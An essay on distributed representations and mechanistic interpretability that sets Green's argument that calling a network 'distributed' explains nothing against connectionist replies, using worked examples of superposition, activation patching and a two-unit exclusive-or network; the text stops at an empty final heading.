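# Distributed representations, circuits, and what counts as explaining a neural network

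## Distributed representations, circuits and the question of explanation

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements, joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure adjusts these strengths a little at a time until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the rules by which the network recognises a face or finishes a sentence. A common answer to how a trained network works is that its knowledge is distributed, meaning that it lies in the joint activity of many elements rather than in any single place. Psychologists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s over whether that answer explains anything. The argument has returned with large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, and with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps by which such networks turn input into output.

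### Units, weights and activations

The elements of a neural network are called units, or neurons. Each unit outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight (the strength) of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as a threshold, to the sum. Input units receive their activations from outside the network, output units deliver the result, and the units in between are called hidden units.

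In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Green (2001) works through a network small enough to check by hand. Two input units, A and B, have activations of 1 and 0. Hidden unit C receives A through a weight of 0.5 and B through a weight of 0.3, so its activation is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.5. Hidden unit D, with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, has an activation of 0.4. Output unit E, with weights of 1.5 from C and 0.8 from D, receives 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.07. This exceeds its threshold of 1.0, so E switches on.

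Most of the arithmetic inside a large network is of this sort, but there is far more of it. The weights come from training, which compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example.

### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), gave the standard definitions. A local representation uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in the patterns for many things. Training tends to produce distributed representations in a network's hidden units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, developed one characteristic pattern across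 all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, rather than a separate unit for each.

The word "distributed" has never had just one meaning, though. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts how the philosopher van Gelder, in 1991, found researchers using it for codes that spend several units on each item, for codes built from broadly tuned units with overlapping ranges, and for codes in which the same units serve several items at once. A more useful division for present purposes comes from the interpretability researcher Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, who separates composition from superposition. He borrows an example that Thorpe devised in 1989, in which on-off units have to represent coloured shapes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, so sixteen possible items. Here are three codes for them, with four of the sixteen items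 filled in:

| Item | Local code (16 units) | Compositional code (8 units) | Dense code (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | only the "red circle" unit on | "red" and "circle" on | 0110 |
| Red square | only the "red square" unit on | "red" and "square" on | 1011 |
| Green circle | only the "green circle" unit on | "green" and "circle" on | 1001 |
| Green square | only the "green square" unit on | "green" and "square" on | 0011 |

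The middle code is compositional, meaning its units code independent properties that combine to give the item. It is distributed in that it uses two units to represent a red circle, and each of them also helps represent other items. But anyone who learns what the eight units mean can interpret all sixteen patterns. The code also needs fewer units than a local code, and the difference grows quickly. For ten properties with ten possible values each, it would need a hundred units, while a local code would need ten billion. However, it is somewhat less flexible. A later unit that takes a weighted sum of a local code can, for example, respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles, but no weighted sum of the compositional code can do this.

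The dense code gets by with four units because four binary digits make sixteen patterns. This is superposition in its extreme form, with far more items than units. No unit in it means "red" or "square", and the only way to interpret the patterns is to have the full list. (The digits in the table are arbitrary. Any other assignment would do as well.)

Olah uses a counting argument to explain why distributed representations cannot have the full benefits of both composition and superposition. A set of *m* on-off units has 2^*m* patterns. If *n* properties can occur in any combination, representing them takes 2^*n* patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same units can store 2^*m* items. Composition and superposition thus use the same supply of patterns, so two advantages that people credit to distributed representations, generalising to new combinations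 and storing more items than there are units, trade off against each other.

A mixture becomes possible when most features are absent most of the time. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions across units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was rare, it stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles, which caused some interference.

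Representing more features than there are dimensions works well only if the features are rarely active together. For example, five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero removes this false signal. But if the features on either side of a third are both active, the third reads about 0.62 although it is absent, and about 0.31 remains after the subtraction.

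*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that it is still only a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition in this way. Researchers find many units that respond to several unrelated things, as they would expect if the models used superposition. But such units can also arise in a network that has enough units to give every feature its own.

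### The transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). A final step converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

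Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that most later work has taken over. No layer replaces the list of numbers that it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list is therefore a running sum, the residual stream, and apart from a rescaling step its value after layer *L* is

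*h*<sub>*L*</sub> = *h*<sub>0</sub> + (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>1</sub>) + (*a*<sub>2</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*a*<sub>*L*</sub> + *m*<sub>*L*</sub>),

where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the embedding, *a*<sub>*k*</sub> the output of the attention heads in layer *k*, and *m*<sub>*k*</sub> the output of the MLP block in that layer. The attention term is itself a sum with one part for each head, since the heads in a layer work in parallel and independently. An attention head moves information between positions: it takes something from the stream at earlier tokens and adds it to the stream at the current one. An MLP block works on each position separately and contains hidden units of the ordinary kind.

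Because each head and MLP block adds its output to a running sum, one can draw the whole computation as a graph. Each of these components connects to every later one that takes the sum as input. A model with twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block, has 156 components and over eleven thousand connections.

The graph is simple, but the activations that pass along it are harder to interpret. The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special significance, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also point out that, halfway up a fifty-layer transformer, the stream has to carry output from about a hundred times as many MLP units as it has dimensions. The graph therefore shows which parts could influence which, but not what each part contributes.

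### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of this graph's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The best-known example completes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Barez and colleagues distinguish two styles of work. In one, researchers look for a small set of heads and MLP blocks that reproduces a behaviour across a collection of prompts. In the other, they break activations down into features and trace how those lead to the output on a single prompt.

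Finding a circuit requires experiments on the network. The simplest is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. The following example uses invented numbers and a pair of prompts from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The measure, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", is +4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 5 with zeros on the Colosseum prompt reduces the measure to +1.

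So the block matters, but it is hard to say for what, because setting its output to zero removes everything it contributed. That may have included something about the Colosseum, that the sentence is in English, or that it asks for a place. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never receive in normal use. Researchers often substitute a component's average output over many prompts instead, or its output on another prompt.

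Activation patching takes the last of these options and chooses the other prompt with care. The steps are as follows.

1. Run the Colosseum prompt (the "clean" one) and save the output of every component.
2. Run the Louvre prompt (the "corrupted" one) and note the measure, −4.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, and when the computation reaches the MLP block in layer 5, overwrite its output at the position of the landmark with the saved output from the Colosseum run.
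4. Let the later layers compute as usual and read off the measure. Say it is now +2.
5. Work out how much of the clean behaviour has come back: (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.
6. Do the same for every other component.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same fraction as step 5 to study how language models count letters. The fraction is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it completely restored the clean behaviour. Here, patching a single block's output moves the model three quarters of the way from Paris to Rome. The two prompts share their grammar, language and topic, so the effect must have to do with the landmark.

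That precision also limits what the comparison can detect. Both prompts ask for a city, so any component that makes the answer a city rather than a country will look irrelevant. Finding it would require a different pair, with one prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and another that asks for its country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure, or the way of corrupting the prompt, could also change the conclusions a researcher drew.

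Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that this tests something different. In the circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit responds to the two words together, so the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the unit breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. But in a run on random words, restoring the head alone doesn't bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. Only restoring the unit does. If two heads do the same job and either is sufficient, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect. A researcher who only corrupted the heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

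These tests identify components, and researchers use path patching to establish the connections between them. Path patching changes a component's output for only one of the components that receive it. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can ablate the rest of the network and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour, a property called faithfulness.

### What needs explaining

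Even if all this has worked and the block in layer 5 belongs to a faithful circuit, we would still not know its causal role, meaning what it computes within the mechanism. Patching shows only that a part matters. The block might look up the city, pass on a result from an earlier layer, or strengthen an answer that other components have already determined.

It also helps to distinguish what is being explained from what explains it. One person may want to know why the model produced "Rome" on a particular occasion, while another wants to know how it locates landmarks in general, including ones that rarely came up in training. An explanation that satisfies the first person may be of little use to the second. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats generalisation, the network's success on data it has not met before, as the proper thing to explain.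 The explanation might involve single units, features, circuits, the geometry of activity across a whole layer, or the training that produced the weights.

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network and every activation on any input, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. For Green's five units, these numbers more or less are the explanation. For a network with millions of weights, they give an equally complete description, yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody they know feels they grasp how such a network works. People can point to the weights and the elementary operations, but they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. By contrast, students understand the code that defines such a network and lets it learn, and that code takes fewer than a hundred lines.

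Researchers have given four answers to this gap. Green argues in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that calling the knowledge distributed explains nothing. In his example, a historian whose network predicts revolutions through 72 uninterpreted hidden units has learned very little about revolutions. Defenders of distributed representations, including Hinton and colleagues, argue that patterns across units are explanatory because similar patterns have similar effects, which is why a network that learns something about chimpanzees also applies it to gorillas. Elhage and colleagues study circuits, and report that in small transformers a specific type of attention head can explain how the model uses earlier text to predict what comes next. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that no short internal explanation exists, because a capable network contains mostly detail about a complicated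 world, and no compact description could include that detail and still work.

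## The argument that calling a network distributed explains nothing

Green aimed his argument at psychology. From the late 1980s, many psychologists trained small networks to do things that people do, such as reading words aloud, and offered them as models of how the mind does those things. They called the approach connectionism. These networks were better than older programs built from explicit rules at learning new tasks more or less from scratch, coping with incomplete information and working after moderate damage. Green asked what anyone had learned about the mind from these successes.

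Green first published the argument in 1998, in the online journal *Psycoloquy*, where it drew more than a dozen commentaries and replies. In his 2001 paper, he describes a network he built, LOGINET2, which rewrites expressions of propositional logic, for example turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". He trained it on 80% of the standard transformations, and it then carried out the other 20% correctly without further training. The input and output units had plain logical meanings, but Green could describe the hidden layer only by its arithmetic, and the same process performed every transformation.

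### Unit 123 and the historian

Green begins by noting that scientists often postulate things they cannot observe, and normally expect that removing one would cause a specific and predictable failure. Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait, and genes let him predict the proportions in which traits would appear in later generations. Atkinson and Shiffrin's theory of memory contains a short-term store and a long-term store, and psychologists spent much of the 1960s and 1970s trying to block one so they could study the other alone. A symbolic model of grammar from 1985 contains a rule called ATTACH-NOUN. The modeller can explain why the rule is there, because without it the program would fail to attach nouns to noun phrases and its output would be ungrammatical.

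Green then asks what reason there is for "unit 123" in a trained network. He thinks the answer is probably "No reason in particular", since the network would do about as well without it. He concedes that this can't be true of every unit in turn, because a network that keeps losing units must eventually get worse. But researchers usually include many more units than the network needs, since spare units speed up learning and help the network generalise.

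The total number of units is just as hard to defend. Suppose a network with 326 units correctly predicts how people perform some task. Nobody would conclude that the mind uses exactly 326 units for it, since 325 or 350 might have worked equally well. A modeller can retreat to the claim that some network of roughly this type can do the task. Green objects that this gives up most of the theory's content. He appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should make bold conjectures that could turn out false, and argues that the weaker claim is not very bold.

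His best-known example moves the problem to a subject unrelated to neurons. A historian who wants to understand political revolutions builds a network whose inputs encode variables such as the state of the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas in circulation. The outputs stand for possible outcomes: a revolution, an uprising that forces significant change, one that superficial concessions defuse, or one that the government puts down. Between the inputs and outputs he places exactly 72 hidden units, which the historian says hold a distributed representation of the social and political situation. The simulation works very well, even reproducing events in the right order over several years on either side of each uprising.

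The historian can't conclude from the network's 72 hidden units that revolution involves 72 factors. If the units had corresponded to leaders, parties or some derived social variable, Green says, he might have had a case. Instead, he can only repeat that the units hold a distributed representation of the situation, and add that the network must be close to the truth because it gets so many cases right.

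Green also suspects that the historian's network gets its outputs right because each uninterpreted unit adds degrees of freedom, which are quantities that training can adjust until the outputs match the data. If the network has, say, twenty inputs and four outputs, its 72 hidden units come with 72 × 20 + 72 × 4 = 1,728 weights, far more than the number of revolutions in history. A model with that many adjustable weights can fit the record without resembling whatever produced it. Green says that the success of connectionist models where symbolic ones fail may owe as much to this freedom as to any real insight into cognition.

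This is the weaker part of his case, as his own LOGINET2 shows. Spare degrees of freedom can explain a good fit to the training examples, but they can't by themselves explain correct answers on the 20% of transformations left out of training. The trained weights evidently captured something about logic, though it remained just as hard to say what.

### Neurons, atoms and laboratory rats

The obvious reply is that the units stand for neurons, and nobody expects a single neuron to mean "economic crisis". Green would accept this if connectionists meant it literally, but he finds that they seldom do, and for good reason. A typical unit excites some of the units it connects to and inhibits others, while most neurons in the mammalian brain do only one or the other. Connectionists could answer that a unit stands for a small group of neurons. But a small group of neurons can also carry out a symbolic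 rule, so the same defense would be open to rule-based models, and connectionism would gain no advantage over them.

Green also considers a comparison with early atomic theory, which explained visible matter by millions of invisible things of mostly unknown character. He replies that we know what atoms are and can look for them in any piece of matter at high enough magnification. He adds that physicists have plenty of independent evidence about molecules, whereas connectionists had introduced their units solely to make the models behave as desired. In his later dissertation, *Do Connectionist Networks Model Cognition?* (2004), Green holds that it had still never been completely clear what the components of these networks correspond to.

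The psychologist Michael McCloskey had reached a similar verdict earlier, but drew a friendlier conclusion from it. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), he argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. As Coltheart recounts in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, cognitive psychologists had long valued simulation as a way to check that a theory was sufficient and complete. To do this, they had to start with a theory and turn it into a program. Training produces the working program first, so researchers can obtain a network that reads without having a theory of reading.

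McCloskey proposed that psychologists use networks the way they use laboratory animals, running experiments that would be impossible or unethical on people and then applying the results to people. Green objects that researchers can generalise from rats to humans because the two share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, but nothing guarantees that a network resembles a human in the relevant ways. He adds that a network is a formal system, so running it is more like doing a calculation than an experiment. Both objections apply only when the network is used as a stand-in for something else.

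### Answers that fit every outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, made a more general version of the complaint in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. He objects to explaining intelligence by calling it emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction of many simple elements. He points out that everything larger than a quark fits that description, including a market crash. This explanation yields no new predictions, and it has no internal parts that one could alter to see what would follow. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether its meaning changes.

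Yudkowsky accepts the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because a specific model, quantum electrodynamics, describes those interactions and can be judged on its merits. He objects to "emerges" only when people use it in place of a model.

The historian's phrase does poorly on the deletion test. "The hidden units hold a distributed representation of the situation" conveys little more than "the hidden units hold a representation of the situation", which conveys little more than that the network works. Researchers added to the problem by using "distributed" in several senses, as van Gelder had already complained in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989).

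Put together, Green's case and Yudkowsky's give the following argument.

1. To explain why a network behaves in a certain way, a statement must tell that behaviour apart from others. Something in it would have to be different if the network behaved differently.
2. Every network of the usual kind consists of many parts that interact, whatever it does.
3. So "the knowledge is distributed over many interacting parts" would be equally true of the historian's network if it forecast the weather, or if it got every revolution wrong.
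4. So the statement does not explain why the network predicts revolutions.

One objection is that calling a code distributed rules out its having one unit for each thing. This lets us predict that destroying a single unit will make many answers slightly worse, rather than wipe out one item and leave the rest untouched. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergent" against Yudkowsky in a similar way, arguing that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys something that "consciousness is a phenomenon" does not.

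The prediction is real, and it shows that the first premise depends on the comparison someone has in mind. Distribution is a reasonable explanation for why a damaged network declines gradually when a damaged rule-based program crashes, because the network has it and the program lacks it. But people who ask how a network does something usually want to know how it does that task rather than another. Networks that do other tasks are distributed too, so distribution can't explain the difference.

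### An example with two hidden units

A very small network that computes exclusive-or shows what calling a network distributed leaves unexplained, and what would explain it. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs can do this, so the network needs a hidden layer.

Let *s* be the number of inputs that are on. The two hidden units use ReLU, a function common in modern networks, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. They compute

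*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*s*) and *h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*s* − 1),

and the output is *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>. Here it is easy to say what each unit does. The first counts the inputs that are on, and the second comes on only when both are. When it does, the output weight of −2 cancels the count.

Now recode the hidden layer by mixing the two activations:

*u* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> and *v* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>.

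Since *h*<sub>1</sub> = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = (*u* − *v*)/2, the output *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> becomes −0.5*u* + 1.5*v*. This change of coordinates keeps all the answers the same, like the rotation of the residual stream that leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged.

| Inputs on (*s*) | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub> | *u* | *v* | −0.5*u* + 1.5*v* |
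|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the recoded version both numbers are active whenever any input is on, and both contribute to the answer. The unit that came on only for "both" has disappeared into the mixture. Removing parts also tells us less than before. In the original network, setting *h*<sub>2</sub> to zero spoils only the case where both inputs are on, which is just the kind of specific failure that Green expects from a proper part of a theory. In the recoded one, setting either *u* or *v* to zero changes the output in every case where anything is on. (The number *v* does still have a simple reading, since it is 1 whenever at least one input is on. With *u*, whose values are 0, 1 and 3, there isn't much to say.)

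The network's computation of exclusive-or is now distributed over *u* and *v*. But changing only the output weights makes it compute something else. With 0.5*u* − 0.5*v*, it computes "and", which is 1 only if both inputs are on. With 0.5*u* + 0.5*v*, it outputs the number of inputs that are on. All three networks have the same hidden layer and are distributed over the same two numbers, so someone who knew only that could not tell which function a given network computes.

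"Count the inputs, and cancel the count if both are on" does pick out the right one, and it is true of both codings. More exactly, the rule is to count the inputs and subtract two for each one beyond the first. It also predicts the output in untried cases. If each input is half on, the count is 1, so the output should be 1, the same as for one input fully on. If we attach a third input with the same weight and switch all three on, the output should be −1. Both codings give this result, the original as 3 − 2 × 2 and the recoded one as −0.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 1. A person who knew only that the network computes exclusive-or would have no reason to expect the output in either case.

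So it was possible to explain a distributed network without finding a separate role for each unit, by describing what the pattern *u*, *v* carries (a count, and whether it exceeds one) and how the output weights use it. The example is easy because two inputs leave little to describe. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a brief explanation exists for a network with billions of weights.

### The replies from connectionists

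Several of Green's critics said that he had looked for the theory in the wrong place. The psychologist Morris Goldsmith put this most directly in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998): "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models." On this view, a network is a tool for developing and testing ideas, which the researcher then presents in an article. The theoretical terms of connectionism refer to functional properties of whole networks, not to units and weights, so a researcher no more has to justify unit 123 than an engineer has to justify a particular grain of sand in the concrete.

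His main example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients sometimes misread a word as one that looks similar and sometimes as one with a related meaning, and the two kinds of mistake seem unrelated. In 1991 Hinton and Shallice reproduced the combination by damaging a network they had trained to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. One could ask, in Green's spirit, whether this result had anything to do with reading or was an accident of how they had built the network.

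Plaut and Shallice investigated this in 1993. They varied the number of units, how the units were layered and connected, the training procedure, the definition of the task, and the method of scoring the network before and after damage. The pattern of errors hardly changed. Plaut concluded that the pattern arose because, in every version, the meanings of familiar words had become stable attractors. An attractor is a pattern of activity that the network moves towards when it starts from a similar pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

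This is a good answer to Green's question about 326 units. He argues that we learn nothing in particular from the model, because a different number would have worked as well. Plaut and Shallice used the same kind of fact as evidence: they changed the optional features, found that the errors persisted, and concluded that the attractors were essential. Their claim could have failed, since the errors might have depended on the number of layers. According to Goldsmith, their account named four properties: distributed representations, attractors, the learning procedure and the richer meanings of concrete words. Distributed representations help explain the errors when combined with the other three.

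Mark Seidenberg, who studies reading, had defended connectionism on different grounds a few years before Green wrote. In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) he distinguished between using networks as a statistical tool for analysing complex data and using connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. He thought the second use could produce explanatory theories and not merely descriptive ones, a contrast he borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky. As Goldsmith explains it, a descriptive theory organises the data about one phenomenon and predicts more of them, while an explanatory theory derives the phenomenon from a few concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. By that measure, the memory stores and grammar rules that Green admires could turn out to be merely descriptive.

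Seidenberg's own example was a model of reading aloud he had built with McClelland. Most researchers believed that readers use two processes, a set of rules for regular words and a memory for irregular ones such as "have" or "pint". Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles both, as well as made-up words, without a stored list of words. They also linked the effects of how common a word is and how consistently its spelling maps onto sound, which others had treated separately. They stated some of their claims in advance and arrived at others by working with the model.

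Green asked for bold conjectures, and the single-process claim is surely one, since it contradicted the leading theory and experiments on readers could count against it. But the general principles can't be the whole explanation. Seidenberg says a connectionist theory combines them with "domain-specific boundary conditions", which here include the structure of English spelling. Networks that read and networks that predict revolutions share the same principles, so any difference between the two has to come from these conditions. Seidenberg's version of connectionism therefore meets the first premise of the argument above through its boundary conditions, which aren't about networks in general.

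In *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, Grainger and Jacobs (1998) largely accepted Green's argument, which they called "a now standard critique", but said that it applied only to networks with distributed hidden units. In a localist network, every unit has an unambiguous meaning. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of letter perception, for example, has units for letters and for words, and its builders set the connections by hand. Its parts therefore refer to recognisable things, as Green demands, and it is more precise than a verbal theory. Grainger and Jacobs also acknowledged that models of any kind become less transparent as they grow.

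This reply to Green concedes most of what he wanted, and it offers little help with an already trained network, whose units have whatever meanings training gave them. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 1986 that distributed codes were worth having only if they brought greater efficiency or useful emergent properties that local codes could not easily provide. Modern networks get their abilities from training that doesn't assign meanings to units in advance, so asking for a localist version means asking for a different network.

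Green's argument still holds against the historian, who offers only the word "distributed". But these replies refute a stronger conclusion that Green comes close to drawing, that a model can't teach us anything if its individual units have no interpretation. The attractor account and the counting rule for *u* and *v* don't interpret units one by one, but both describe how the whole pattern is organised and what follows from that. Goldsmith admits that connectionists had more of this work to do, but Green was wrong to suggest that they could only present a working model without explaining it.

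### When the network itself is the thing to explain

Green asked whether a network explains cognition. Today people usually ask how the network itself works, because they rely on it or worry about it whether or not it resembles a mind. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that researchers should use discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover the functional organisation of AI systems, and gives safety as one reason to seek this understanding.

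Several of Green's objections then no longer apply. He complained that there was no independent evidence for the units, but in a language model the units are part of the thing under study. If the model has 326 units, that is a fact about it. It also doesn't matter whether networks resemble people as rats do, because nobody is generalising from networks to people. Green also thought researchers should establish that a unit corresponds to something real before asking what it represents, and the units of an artificial network meet that condition from the start.

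His question about unit 123 also changes meaning. A psychologist had to say why the theory should include that unit, whereas a researcher studying the network wants to know what the unit does, and can begin to find out by ablating it. The network might do just as well without it, as Green guessed. But this would now be a finding that needs interpretation, because another unit may do the same job, as with the two redundant attention heads in Heimersheim and Nanda's discussion.

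The objection about degrees of freedom can also apply to a researcher's description of a language model. The number of weights in the model is not open to this objection, because the weights are what the theory has to account for. But the researcher chooses, among other things, which activations to group together and what to call them. With enough such choices, a description could be made to fit almost any behaviour, and Green's objection to the historian's 72 units would then apply to it.

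The numbered argument applies unchanged to chatbots, because none of its premises mentions minds. If someone asks how a chatbot adds two numbers, the answer "the knowledge is distributed" explains nothing, just as it explained nothing about revolutions, because it would be equally true of a chatbot that added them wrongly.

The historian failed to separate the question of how the network predicts revolutions from the question of why revolutions happen. Suppose he examines his 72 units and discovers that the network has been counting gaps in the records. Archives keep fuller documents on governments that survived, so an uprising with many missing entries is more likely to have succeeded. This discovery would explain very well how the network predicts revolutions, but not why they happen. It would also give anyone planning to use the network on a present-day country a reason to distrust its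 predictions, because the records there have no such gaps.

To make a discovery like this, he would have to know which parts to examine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists dividing a network into more interpretable parts as one of the field's open problems. The program already divides the network into units, and those units are real. But *u* and *v* were also real numbers in the recoded hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, and the explanation was easier to find in two combinations of them, (*u* + *v*)/2 and (*u* − *v*)/2.

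## Explanations in terms of patterns across many units

Defenders of distributed representations see nothing unusual in the exclusive-or network. They think the explanation lies in the pattern across many units, and that a single unit matters only for what it contributes to that pattern. Hinton and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this view in 1986, starting from how a network with a distributed code should behave.

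### Onions, damage and vague units

When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Some of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network generalises what it learned to gorillas.

In a small version with invented numbers, each ape activates four units, two that all apes share and two of its own. An output unit adds up the weights from the active units to give a score for "likes onions", and all the weights start at zero. Training on chimpanzees, with a target of 1, raises each of their four weights to 0.25. Gorillas, which never appear in training, now score 0.5 because they activate the two shared units. The network is then also taught that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, with a target of 0, and training continues until all three scores match their targets. The shared weights settle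 at 0.125, the chimpanzees' own at 0.375, and those of the gibbons and orangutans at −0.125. Gorillas now score 0.25. Hinton and colleagues thought people's expectations would shift in the same way, with the estimate for gorillas falling but perhaps staying above where it began. In a local code, learning that chimpanzees like onions would change only the chimpanzee unit's connections, and generalising to gorillas would take some extra process.

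They also tested the effect of damage on a network trained to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words through 20 intermediate units, each used for many words. After training, the network was correct 99.9% of the time. As expected, removing any one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of a different word.

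Hinton and colleagues trained a network on random pairings of words and meanings, then added noise to its connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. Retraining raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. Words left out of the retraining also improved, even though the pairings were random. All the weights help to store every word, so removing the noise for some words removes it for others. They called this effect a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

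A third result is that units can together encode a position more accurately when each responds to a larger area. Suppose *n* units encode the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. As the dot moves along a line, the code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre is within one radius of it, so the number of distinguishable positions along the line is proportional to *n* × *r*, where *r* is the radius. In a space of *k* dimensions, it is proportional to *n* × *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as accurate, although each unit alone locates the dot less precisely. This works only if few items are present at once and if neighbouring items should have similar effects.

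So calling a representation "distributed" rules something out, but it isn't enough to predict what a network will generalise. That depends on which patterns overlap, and patterns at right angles to each other produce no generalisation. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, say that a model's representations should have the same similarity structure as the brain's, and that it matters less whether single neurons have interpretable responses. A claim about similarity structure gives Green what he asked for, because the network would behave differently if gorillas shared their units with parrots instead of chimpanzees.

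### Can one stored fact be a cause?

Gorillas get their score of 0.25 entirely from the two shared weights, which reflect all three facts. It is natural to say that gorillas score 0.25 because the network learned that chimpanzees like onions, but it is unclear whether one of the three facts can be the cause.

We ordinarily explain what people do by citing particular beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory stores information the way these networks do, there are no separate beliefs, and our everyday theory of the mind is wrong. As Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, a central premise of this argument is that everyday psychology is a theory about the inner causes of behaviour.

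The philosopher Daniel Haybron replied in 2000 that one can properly explain a network's behaviour by citing selected information stored in it. His abstract distinguishes distributed storage from superpositional storage, in which the same weights store many facts. People tend to confuse the two. A fact spread over forty weights that store nothing else is distributed, but it is still located in those weights. Haybron holds that any difficulty comes from superpositional storage. (Olah uses "superposition" for features that share activations, rather than facts that share weights.) The philosopher Andy Clark had also emphasized superposition. In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), he conceded that distributed encodings alone don't set connectionism apart, because rule-based systems can also break items down into small features. Haybron builds on an account of Clark's to argue that even superposed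 information can be a cause, and that citing it is informative.

The ape network suggests how this could be true. If we train it without the chimpanzee fact, gorillas score 0 instead of 0.25. If we leave out the orangutan fact, they score 0.33. So the chimpanzee fact raises the score and the orangutan fact lowers it, though no weight that gorillas use belongs to either fact. The explanation "because it learned that chimpanzees like onions" refers to the first of these effects. But we found the effects by retraining, which is easy with a handful of weights and takes a great deal of compute with billions.

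### State spaces and wiring

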